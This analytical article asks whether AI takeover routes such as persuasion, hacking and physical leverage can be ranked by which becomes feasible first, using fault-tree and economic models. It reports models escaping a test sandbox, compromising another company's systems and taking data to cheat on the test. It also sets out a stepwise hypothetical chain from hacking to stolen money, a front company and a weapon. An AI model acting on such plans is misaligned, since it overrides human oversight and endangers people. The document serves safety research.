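# Whether AI takeover routes are substitutes or complements, and whether they can be ranked by which becomes feasible first

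## The question of which AI takeover route becomes feasible first

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control of the world that humans cannot reverse. Researchers mostly worry about misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers, users or society intended. They have proposed many routes by which such a system could get from running in a data centre to controlling the world. It could persuade people to hand over power, break into the computers that run banks, power grids and armies, or acquire weapons. People who work on AI safety often ask which of these routes will become feasible first.

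Asking which AI takeover route becomes feasible first assumes that the routes are substitutes, each able to succeed alone. If a takeover instead needs persuasion, hacking and weapons together, the first of these to reach a dangerous level may not determine when a takeover becomes feasible, and the ranking people are asking for may not exist.

Experts disagree about whether a takeover will happen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some who think humans could lose control of AI so badly that the species dies out, and others who find this implausible. The question of which route becomes feasible first is conditional. If a misaligned system tried to take over, what would it have to be able to do, and when could it do it?

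### What counts as a takeover

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This definition excludes two other bad outcomes. A group of humans might use AI to seize power for themselves, which is the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Or AI might spread into so many areas of life that people can no longer understand or steer what happens, even though no AI system seized power.

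Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, including the ability to find food, shelter and company. Under disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. Disenfranchisement is closest to what most writers on AI takeover worry about, and it can occur without incapacitation, because people might lose that influence but keep their homes and friends. Bales adds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and considers the case for expecting such power speculative.

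An AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) contrasts two levels of advantage. A "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A "major strategic advantage" is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means ten million deaths or more. An AI with only a major strategic advantage might strike too early, kill hundreds of millions of people, and lose, leaving the surviving humans in charge.

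A takeover could also succeed without killing most people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. The notes are low-effort by their own description, and the numbers are rough. Still, they illustrate why the number of deaths is a poor test of whether a takeover has occurred, especially since a failed attempt could kill a great many people.

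In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to put distinctions of this sort on a graph. They reviewed 130 publications, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for the harm to be estimated. They plotted each by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The graph's three regions are "deviation", which is harm below roughly $1.4 billion; "bounded" loss of control, which is great damage that people can eventually contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is harm that is both maximal and permanent, such as extinction.

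For takeover, persistence is the axis that matters. Unfortunately the graph cannot show it on its own, because Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic cost for both axes. A terrible but reversible disaster has no separate place there, and nor does a bloodless but permanent seizure of power. (They also left human disempowerment out of their study, as too uncertain.)

An AI can also escape its developer without taking over. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves higher privileges, moved from system to system, and took information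 that helped them cheat on the test. The breach was serious, but it did not involve control of the world, and Hugging Face used AI to help reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) uses "correction" for what humans do after an AI starts grabbing power. Correction is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. But as long as people can still hunt down the copies and limit what they do, humans remain in control even though the AI is at large.

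### Persuasion, intrusion and physical leverage

A capability is something an AI can do to a measurable degree. Discussions of takeover keep coming back to three.

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do, including against their own interests. An AI might, for example, convince politicians to approve more data centres and loosen the rules on AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this possibility because each concession would make the next one easier to get.

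Intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and using it. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example.

Physical leverage is the power to act on the material world, through weapons, robots, infrastructure or people who carry out instructions. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI systems with strong hacking skills seize robots that a state's military has already deployed. Seizing a fraction of the forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Forethought's scenario concerns human plotters, but the robots would be just as useful to an AI acting for itself.

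Physical leverage fits awkwardly in this group because it is partly a skill and partly a position that an AI occupies. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* says that every takeover story must explain how something on a computer gains control of a lot of physical resources. Several of the usual explanations depend on the other two capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for physical work. Persuasion is an obvious way to get their help. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* suggests that a capable enough AI could take over robots by hacking or by deceiving their owners, or might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It also allows that AI companies might put their systems in charge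 of fleets of robots, in which case the AI would not need to trick or hack anyone.

### Why people ask which comes first

Part of the reason is that evaluators cannot test everything and want to start with whatever will become dangerous soonest. In January 2026 two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI systems' scores on a set of dangerous capabilities. Their announcement, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, acknowledges that nobody knows exactly where the danger levels lie. The site had set the top of its scale for autonomous work at tasks that take a human expert 8 hours. In the discussion below the announcement, a commenter objected that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, regarded 40 hours as its working lower bound for takeover. The commenter then softened this to an initial guess at a warning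 threshold, but the site still raised the top of its scale to 40 hours.

Which route becomes feasible first also matters for defence. CSIS recommends that safeguards protect the specific barrier that AI is weakening, and the barriers have little in common. Containing a system that can hack requires network controls, while keeping a dangerous virus out of reach requires companies to screen DNA orders. A government that expected intrusion years before any other route would therefore spend differently from one that expected persuasion first.

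Which route becomes feasible first may also affect how long the world has to prepare. Bengio and colleagues warn that managing loss of control could require substantial work in advance. Carlsmith hopes for "warning shots", attempts to seize power by systems still weak enough for humans to stop, and prefers early ones because they leave more time to respond. If one capability matures well before the others, an AI's misuse of it might serve as such a warning. But Carlsmith is wary of relying on such warnings, because people can recognise a problem and still fail to solve it, and more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts would get them caught.

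People have already forecast the order in which some relevant capabilities will arrive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might enhance them. It places bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term, followed by autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research, and then by advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons.

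That list concerns harm by human misusers, and an order makes sense there because a pandemic or a cyberattack can do its damage without help from the other items. Applying the same order to takeover assumes that each item could also give an AI lasting control without help from the others. Nothing in the list supports that assumption, and its compilers did not need it. Safety policies that set a separate danger level for each capability have a similar problem.

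Even for ordinary harms, a strong capability can be insufficient to produce the outcome. CSIS describes a ladder leading to a gate. The gate is the point where a harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are everything that actor can bring, only some of which AI supplies. In one study that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants worked in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed the multistage work. Those models are now old, but the gap between writing a protocol and doing the experiment also applies to takeover, where the missing rungs may be other capabilities.

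### Capabilities and routes

A route is a plan that would end in takeover, together with the capabilities it needs. Routes and capabilities are easy to confuse because they often share a name. "Persuasion" can mean the skill of changing minds or a plan for taking over the world mainly by changing minds. Altman's forecast is about the skill, so it could be exactly right while the plan remained infeasible because another capability it needs was missing.

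An AI might take over by winning the trust of the leaders of the strongest states and governing through them, which would require persuasion and the ability to plan over years. It might instead seize those states' military robots, which would require hacking and the skill to command the robots in the field afterwards. These hypothetical plans are substitutes, because either would be enough. The capabilities within each plan are complements, because the AI would need both. For example, an AI that could hack the robots but not command them could not use them to take over.

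In economics, two things are substitutes if having one makes up for lacking the other, and complements if they are worth more together than apart. Strict complements are useless unless all of them are present. In the invented example, the routes are substitutes and the capabilities within each route are complements. Whether routes are substitutes or complements is therefore a separate question from whether capabilities are, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Capabilities within a route might also be substitutes. For example, an AI that needs a password can trick an employee into giving it away or exploit a flaw in the software.

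Any complete route ends in takeover by definition, so an AI needs only one. If somebody blocks that route, whether the AI still has another depends on how much the routes share. TakeOverBench lists four takeover scenarios and the capabilities each requires. Its weapons and persuasion scenarios share at least four requirements: hacking, long-term planning, situational awareness, and the ability to self-replicate. On those lists, an AI that could not hack could carry out neither scenario. A scenario in which AIs in powerful positions collude does not require hacking but does require political strategy, planning and situational awareness. The scenario in which an AI improves itself has only one listed requirement, skill at AI development.

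The capability lists reflect their compilers' judgement. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AIs have the capabilities it lists, but no experiment has tested whether those capabilities are sufficient. The lists do show how the persuasion route can depend on AIs gaining the ability to hack.

### "And" and "or"

Risk analysts have matching terms, "conjunctive" and "disjunctive". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together ("A and B and C") and disjunctive if any one of them is enough ("A or B or C"). A conjunctive disaster is at most as probable as its least probable condition, while a disjunctive one is at least as probable as its most probable condition. With three independent conditions,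 each with a probability of one half, the chance of disaster is one in eight if it needs all of them and seven in eight if it needs any one. Real cases mix the two, as in "(A and B) or C", and the two invented plans have the form "(A and B) or (C and D)".

The same logic applies to timing. An "or" is satisfied once its earliest condition is met, and an "and" only once its last condition is met. A few numerical examples are needed to show exactly when this yields a ranking.

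The entry gives Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares as its example of a disjunctive one. It would be a mistake to read those labels as answers to the question about capabilities. Carlsmith's argument joins six conditions with "and", but they concern such things as whether people deploy misaligned systems and whether correction fails. About capabilities the same work leans the other way, and remarks that even specialised systems can be very dangerous: one that is good at hacking and copying itself can spread far and wide, one good at science can design a new virus, one good at social manipulation can turn an election. (Dangerous, in these examples, falls well short of takeover.)

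Sotala deliberately describes separate paths to disaster, any one of which could be enough. This answers critics who complained, rightly in Sotala's opinion, that the standard story of a superintelligence escaping and conquering the world includes too many specific details. Yet Sotala also says that many different combinations of capabilities could be as dangerous as superintelligence, so some of the paths require several capabilities together.

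Some writers on AI takeover hold that a single capability, if strong enough, could make a takeover possible by itself or let the AI acquire whatever else it needed. Others hold that a takeover needs several capabilities at once, so the last to arrive matters more than the first. Still others hold that a sufficiently general AI would acquire all of the capabilities so close together that their order would hardly matter.

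## How to tell whether an order of routes exists: a model with worked numbers

Forecasters could agree on when AI will become dangerously good at persuasion, intrusion and gaining physical leverage, and still disagree about when a takeover becomes feasible, because the dates do not show whether a takeover requires all of these capabilities, any one of them, or some combination. Economists and safety engineers have faced the same problem in other settings, and their methods yield a simple rule for calculating the takeover date in each case.

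### Weakest link and best shot

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates two extreme structures with a walled city. A single wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch, but if there are several walls, only the highest matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had compared these structures in 1983 under the names "weakest link" and "best shot". He studied how much people voluntarily contribute to something they all share, and found that they shirk less under weakest link, where nobody can leave the job to somebody else. Varian adds a middle case, in which total effort counts, and notes that many systems mix all three.

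In a takeover, the capabilities correspond to the stretches of wall. Under best shot, the AI's strongest capability determines how close it is to taking over. Under weakest link, its weakest capability does, so an AI that cannot persuade anyone gets no closer by being a brilliant hacker instead of a mediocre one. Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join it, since each newcomer might be the worst. Similarly, adding a requirement to a takeover plan can delay the plan but never speed it up. Adding an alternative plan has the opposite effect on the timing of a takeover.

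*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) provides a less extreme structure. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at launch made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer models production as a series of tasks. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that the worker preserves when performing it. Leaving aside capital and scale, output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. Ten tasks at 0.95 each preserve about 60% of the value.

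Suppose a takeover plan has three steps, and the AI has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of two of them but only 0.1 at the other. If the chances are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.081. Raising the poor step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles that. Raising one of the good steps from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.09, which is still something, whereas under a strict weakest link it would be nothing. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality: two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one. (An AI can run many copies of itself, so this assumption is less obvious for takeover than for restaurants.)

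### Fault trees

Safety engineers draw such structures as fault trees. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Labs introduced these in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. The failure under study, called the top event, sits at the top of the tree. Below it are the events that could cause it, connected by AND gates where all are needed and OR gates where any one is enough. A "minimal cut set" is a combination of component failures that is enough to bring the system down, but would not be if any one of them were removed. If the top event is a takeover and each component failure is the arrival of a capability, a minimal cut set is a route with no unnecessary requirements.

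Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors, so that it can keep running when one fails. Both processors use the same power supply, which appears in two branches of the tree, and its failure stops them both. Someone who counted branches would overestimate the protection the extra processor gives. Takeover routes that look separate on a diagram can also depend on the same thing.

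Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for AI. Their scenario starts with a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own design, or build better successors, until the result is far more intelligent than humans. They join six conditions by AND:

- It is possible to reach superintelligence by self-improvement.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
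- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The first three conditions give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, and the others lead it to use that advantage to cause a catastrophe. In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, so a takeover would need only the first three conditions. There are OR gates lower down. For instance, a seed AI could have a novel design or be a digital copy of a human brain. The copy involves another AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and simulate it.

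None of the six conditions is a capability such as persuasion or intrusion. Barrett and Baum mention persuasion in passing, as a way for an AI to get past the people guarding it, and taking control of other computers, as a strength that some seed AIs might have. The tree has no dates and no branch for the capabilities that make up a decisive strategic advantage, so it cannot rank takeover routes, which they did not design it to do.

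Barrett and Baum's most useful device for the ranking question is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which they use when they don't know which of the two is right. One example is the set of measures that might make an AI's goals safe, where one good measure might be enough or every measure might be necessary. An analyst can run the model both ways and put a probability on each version. The choice between AND and OR is easy to get wrong, even in a careful model. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the confinement of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they replace the *or* with *and*.

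### The rule for dates

A route becomes feasible when its last capability arrives, and a takeover becomes feasible when the earliest route does:

T = min over routes of (max over the route's capabilities of arrival time)

Here T is the takeover date, and a capability "arrives" when it reaches the level the route requires. The last capability to arrive is the route's binding capability. This weakest link is a maximum in the formula because the terms are arrival dates, not levels of ability.

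This is a standard result in reliability theory. *Multilevel Monte Carlo for Reliability Theory* (Aslett, Nagapetyan and Vollmer, 2016) gives the same formula for when a machine breaks down, with minimal cut sets in place of routes. Computer security has a version too, in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025), which analyses trees of the steps in a cyberattack. A thief who wants a user's data might need both a password and a decryption key, and might get the password by blackmail, by phishing or through a software flaw. The minimum time follows the min-max rule if the thief can work on several steps at once, but if the steps must come one after another, the times of steps joined by an AND add up.

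The rule for takeover therefore assumes that AI develops its capabilities in parallel. Suppose intrusion arrives in year 1, persuasion in year 3 and physical leverage in year 8, all counted from the same starting point. A route that needs all three becomes feasible in year 8. If the capabilities instead had to be developed one after another, taking 1, 3 and 8 years, the same route would take 12 years.

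With these dates, the answer depends on the structure, and the table below covers four possible structures. Its last three columns show when each capability could arrive without changing the year a takeover becomes feasible, if the other two capabilities kept their dates.

| What a takeover needs | Takeover feasible | Intrusion | Persuasion | Physical leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Year 1 | Only year 1 | Year 1 or later | Year 1 or later |
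| All three | Year 8 | Year 8 or earlier | Year 8 or earlier | Only year 8 |
| Intrusion and persuasion, or intrusion and physical leverage | Year 3 | Year 3 or earlier | Only year 3 | Year 3 or later |
| Intrusion and physical leverage, or persuasion and physical leverage | Year 8 | Any year, or never | Any year, or never | Only year 8 |

Intrusion arrives first in every row, but the top row is the only one where its date determines when a takeover becomes feasible. Someone who knew only that AI had become dangerously good at hacking could not tell whether a takeover was already feasible or seven years away.

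The routes in the third row have an order. Intrusion with persuasion becomes feasible in year 3, and intrusion with physical leverage in year 8. Persuasion is the binding capability on the earlier route. If intrusion arrived in year 5, the earlier route would also be delayed to year 5, but it would still come first. If intrusion arrived in year 10, both routes would become feasible together that year. If physical leverage arrived in year 2, ahead of persuasion, the order would reverse.

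In the bottom row, both routes become feasible in year 8 because both need physical leverage, which arrives last. Moving its arrival to year 6 or year 20 would move both routes to that year, because "(intrusion and physical leverage) or (persuasion and physical leverage)" is equivalent to "physical leverage, and either intrusion or persuasion". The tie holds as long as physical leverage is the last requirement to be met on both routes. If it arrived in year 2, the intrusion route would become feasible in year 2 and the persuasion route in year 3.

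Fault trees also have a gate between AND and OR, whose output occurs if at least a set number of its inputs occur. If a takeover needed any two of the three capabilities, it would become feasible when the second arrived, in year 3.

A list of routes is unlikely to be complete. Aslett and colleagues prove that leaving out some of the minimal cut sets can make the calculated breakdown time too late but never too early. So a takeover date calculated from a list of known routes is the latest possible date, provided that each route on the list would work. An analyst who considered only intrusion with physical leverage would say year 8, which would be five years too late if intrusion with persuasion were also enough. Overlooking a requirement can make the date too early. If intrusion with persuasion also needed physical leverage, year 3 would be five years too early.

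The rule treats a capability as permanent once it has arrived, but defences can remove it. In the trees that Copae and colleagues study, a defender's action can switch off an attacker's step, and a further attack can switch off the defence. If better software security removed AI's intrusion capability in year 6, a plan that needed all three capabilities would not be feasible in year 8, even though each had arrived by then.

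Real forecasts are also uncertain, and putting average dates into the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose two capabilities are each equally likely to arrive in year 2 or year 6, independently of each other, so the average for each is year 4. A route that needs both has a one in four chance of becoming feasible in year 2 and otherwise becomes feasible in year 6, so its average date is year 5. If either capability were enough, the average would be year 3. Aslett and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to draw a random date for every component, apply the rule to that draw, and average the results over many draws. Their method also allows for components that tend to fail together. If the two capabilities always arrived in the same year, the average would be year 4 whether a takeover needed both or only one.

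Averaging over uncertainty about the gates can also mislead. On the assumed dates, takeover becomes feasible in year 1 if any one of the three is enough and in year 8 if all three are needed. A forecaster who gave these two cases even odds would get an average of year 4.5, a date that is wrong in both cases. Reporting both dates and their odds is more informative.

### When a strength in one capability makes up for a weakness in another

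In the model so far, each capability is either present or absent. In practice, an AI that was very good at intrusion might need only modest skill at persuasion, perhaps because it could read its targets' private messages before talking to them.

Suppose a route succeeds if the AI's persuasion level multiplied by its intrusion level is at least 24. The AI needs persuasion at level 6 if its intrusion is at level 4, but only at level 3 if its intrusion is at level 8. The dangerous level of persuasion therefore depends on the level of intrusion, so we could not tell from a persuasion score of 4 alone whether the route was feasible.

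Economists often describe trade-offs of this sort with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use one to cover everything between weakest link and best shot. For two capabilities at levels a and b, with equal weights that add up to 1, it is a kind of average:

combined level = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) controls how well a high level of one capability makes up for a low level of the other. The table shows the result for an AI with one capability at level 9 and the other at level 1, before and after a one-point improvement in either capability.

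| ρ | Levels 9 and 1 | Levels 10 and 1 | Levels 9 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching +∞ (best shot) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 3 | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 1.82 | 3.27 |
| Approaching −∞ (weakest link) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If a takeover required a combined level of 4, an AI with levels 9 and 1 would be well above that level at ρ = 1 and well below it at ρ = −1, even though its test scores would be the same in both cases. At ρ = 1, adding a point to either capability raises the combined level by the same amount, whereas at ρ = −1, adding a point to the weaker capability raises it about 80 times as much as adding a point to the stronger one. Which value of ρ, if any, describes real capabilities is an empirical question.

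An AI that completely lacks one capability can make up for it with enough of the other only if ρ is above zero. When ρ is zero or below, its combined level is zero however good it is at the other.

Economists use the word "complement" in more than one sense. In Kremer's model, a skilled worker adds more to output when the other workers are skilled too, and many economists would call two inputs complements on that ground alone. Others call two inputs complements if a rise in the price of one leads firms to use less of the other. In *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, Stern (2008) sorted the many definitions, applied them to one well-known dataset and found that they gave considerably different results. He concluded that "there is no one true elasticity of substitution".

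Two capabilities can be complements in Kremer's sense even when a takeover needs only one of them. With ρ = ½ and a required combined level of 4, raising persuasion from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the combined level if the AI has no intrusion ability, and 1.75 if its intrusion is at level 9. Each capability adds more when the other is higher, so they are complements in Kremer's sense. But an AI with intrusion at level 16 and no persuasion also reaches a combined level of 4, so evidence that persuasion and intrusion strengthen each other does not show that a takeover needs both.

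These formulas also require an analyst to put persuasion and intrusion on a common scale before averaging them, and there is no obvious way to compare winning over a senator with breaking into a power station. Relabelling the persuasion scale so that level 1 becomes level 2 would change most of the numbers in the table. The min-max rule avoids this problem because it compares only dates, which are in the same units for every capability.

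### Three ways a ranking can fail

In the simplest case where the routes have no order, they all require the capability that arrives last. If that capability is physical leverage, all the routes become feasible on the same day. Even perfect predictions of when AI will master intrusion and persuasion would not help to order the routes, though they would still be useful for other purposes, such as anticipating cybercrime.

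A ranking can also fail because the thresholds depend on one another. Suppose that, for the route that needs persuasion times intrusion to reach 24, persuasion reaches level 3 in year 3 and level 6 in year 6. If intrusion reaches level 8 by year 3, the route becomes feasible in year 3, but if intrusion stalls at level 4, the route becomes feasible only in year 6. A rival route that becomes feasible in year 5 would come second in the first case and first in the second, so a forecast of persuasion alone cannot determine the order. A joint forecast of both capabilities could still rank the two routes, but the ranking would hold only for that forecast, and the question of whether persuasion or intrusion "gets there first" would have no answer.

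Finally, two routes may be the same plan under different names. Suppose that in a "persuasion route" an AI manipulates officials using secrets from their stolen email, and in a "hacking route" it breaks into ministries using passwords it has persuaded staff to reveal. Both routes need intrusion and persuasion. If they need them at the same levels, they become feasible at the same moment whatever the arrival dates, unlike the routes that tied over physical leverage. If one route requires everything that another does and one thing more, it can tie with that route but never come before it. Fault-tree analysts would remove the longer route from the list because it is not a minimal cut set.

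The routes can be ranked when each requires a definite list of capabilities, the required levels do not depend on the AI's other abilities, and the AI gains the last capability for each route at a different time. To identify only the first route, it is enough that one becomes feasible before all the others.

Forecasters may not need precise dates to tell which route becomes feasible first. One route needs intrusion and persuasion, and another needs intrusion and physical leverage. The persuasion route comes first whenever physical leverage is the last of the three capabilities to arrive. If forecasters were sure that intrusion would arrive by year 4, persuasion between years 2 and 5, and physical leverage between years 6 and 12, they could be sure that the persuasion route would come first, even without knowing whether intrusion or persuasion would arrive earlier. If physical leverage might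 arrive as early as year 4, its range would overlap with the range for persuasion, and they could give only the odds.

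## The view that one strong capability could be enough

An AI with one outstanding capability might be able to take over the world by using it to get whatever else the takeover requires. A good enough hacker can steal money, for example, and money can pay for weapons research. If this is right, persuasion, hacking and weapons design are alternative starting routes, and it makes sense to ask which of them will become feasible for AI first.

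### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom gives the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six tasks that would help an AI gain power and says that an AI good enough at one of them has a "superpower".

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
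| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Break out of confinement, steal money and computing power, hijack infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Among the superpowers, social manipulation corresponds to persuasion and hacking to intrusion. Physical leverage is not on the list, but an AI could use several of the superpowers to get it, by hijacking robots, inventing weapons, or paying people to do physical work.

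Bostrom sets a high bar for a superpower. In intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the AI must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation put together. For the other three superpowers, he compares the AI with whoever it is up against, such as security experts or the people it wants to influence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, applies the stricter standard to all six. So even if one superpower would be enough for a takeover, being somewhat better than human experts at the same task might not be.

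### Turning one capability into another

Bostrom argues that an AI with some of the six superpowers could acquire the rest. An AI that excelled at improving AI could give itself the other five. An AI that was superb at strategy might arrange to become the system that human researchers chose to improve. He thinks strategising and social manipulation together would also be enough to obtain the full set.

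The items on his list can be combined into a complete chain from hacking to weapons, though the list doesn't spell one out. Suppose an AI is a superb hacker, has ordinary human ability at everything else, and wants a weapon it cannot design.

1. It breaks into financial systems and steals money.
2. It moves the money into accounts belonging to a front company.
3. The company rents computers and hires scientists, who believe they are working for a normal business.
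4. The scientists, together with extra copies of the AI running on the rented computers, do the research that the AI could not have done alone.
5. The company pays contractors to build the weapon, and the AI uses it or threatens to.

Here the AI uses money to make up for its weakness in technology research. Bostrom also retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the AI's superhuman ability is technology research. The AI designs proteins that assemble into primitive molecular machines, orders the DNA by email from commercial laboratories, and pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the vials. The machines then build better machines. Bostrom points out that only the design work is beyond human ability, since people fool gullible strangers on the internet every day.

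But however good the AI in this scenario is at chemistry, it still has to get someone to mix the vials by fooling, paying or blackmailing them. The claim that one capability is enough is therefore best read as saying that an AI needs only one extraordinary capability, provided it has ordinary human levels of the others.

Conversion also takes time, which affects when a takeover becomes feasible. Suppose again that intrusion arrives in year 1, persuasion in year 3 and physical leverage in year 8. A takeover needing all three would then become feasible in year 8. If an AI could turn intrusion into physical leverage in four years, the takeover would become feasible in year 5. Delaying intrusion by a year would then delay the takeover by a year, whereas without conversion the delay would make no difference.

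If an AI could instantly convert intrusion into both of the other capabilities, the takeover would be feasible in year 1, just as if intrusion alone were enough. If converting intrusion into physical leverage took more than seven years, it would be no faster than waiting for physical leverage to arrive by other means. So whether one capability can substitute for another depends partly on how quickly an AI can convert one into the other.

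Whether one strong capability is enough also depends on who is trying to stop the AI. Bostrom's most general claim is that a system with a sufficient set of capabilities can acquire any others it lacks. He makes this claim about a world with no competing agents, where the capabilities needed are very modest. He thinks present-day humanity would have them if it were united, patient and careful about risks to its survival. But an AI attempting a takeover has opponents by definition, and they can freeze its accounts or switch off its computers. Bostrom accepts that an AI's effective power depends on what its competitors can do.

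Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* argued about an AI that is superb at trading shares but can do nothing else. One worried that it might gather trillions of dollars, enough to buy its owners a lot of power and pay for research into more general AI. Another replied that people would close the stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance, and would make buyers sign for shares in person, on paper. If that is right, the AI's trading skill would stop being useful once it became a threat.

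### Sotala's crucial capabilities

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Superintelligence is worrying because it would include the abilities needed for a takeover, so an AI with only those abilities ought to be just as worrying. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. These could emerge, in Sotala's view, at any point between narrow AI, which does a limited range of tasks, and full superintelligence. This answers people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI wouldn't need to be superhuman in all of them to be dangerous.

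How capable an AI would have to be to pose a major risk depends on its circumstances. In biological warfare, for example, it depends on how well the world can defend itself against biological attack. An agent in the right position may need no unusual skill. Sotala notes that someone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

*How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (SammyDMartin and Clarke, 2021) contains a more explicit case for a single capability. It introduces two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that compare seven existing takeover stories and add some new ones. In one new story, the AI that takes over isn't much more capable than its rivals but has "a single good trick". The trick might be exceptional manipulation, a specific deadly technology, or skill at cyberattacks, any of which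 could let it exploit both humans and other AIs.

SammyDMartin and Clarke developed this scenario by assuming that the bar for takeover is low and working out what else would have to be true, so the scenario is not evidence that the bar is low. They conclude that human society would need some special vulnerability that a narrow system could find without an extraordinary research effort. Possible examples are vulnerability to viruses and to manipulation. Nobody has shown that either would let an AI take control and keep it.

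They also observe that an AI needs less ability if it starts from a stronger position. An AI that already runs factories and drones has less left to seize than one that escapes from a laboratory with nothing. In the first case, though, humans have already handed over control of physical resources, and the AI's one strong capability only has to supply the rest.

### Why Sotala lowers the bar

Sotala chose the three crucial capabilities because an AI could use them to inflict major damage. They have to provide a major strategic advantage, meaning the ability to cause ten million deaths, rather than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. One reason for the lower standard is that an AI might destroy humanity and itself in the same attack. That would plainly be a catastrophe, but the AI would never have had a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, because it would never have dominated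 the world.

Smaller catastrophes might also lead to larger ones. Sotala suggests that a disaster could leave institutions struggling and make it harder for countries to coordinate or plan ahead, so that the next AI to get out of control does more harm. SammyDMartin and Clarke similarly describe a run of medium-sized disasters that weakens society so much that a less capable AI can take over. A failed attack by one AI could therefore let another succeed sooner.

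An AI might have reason to attack before it is ready. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success if it attacks today and would have a 60% chance in two years, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will have taken over by then. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to attack today, even though it will probably fail.

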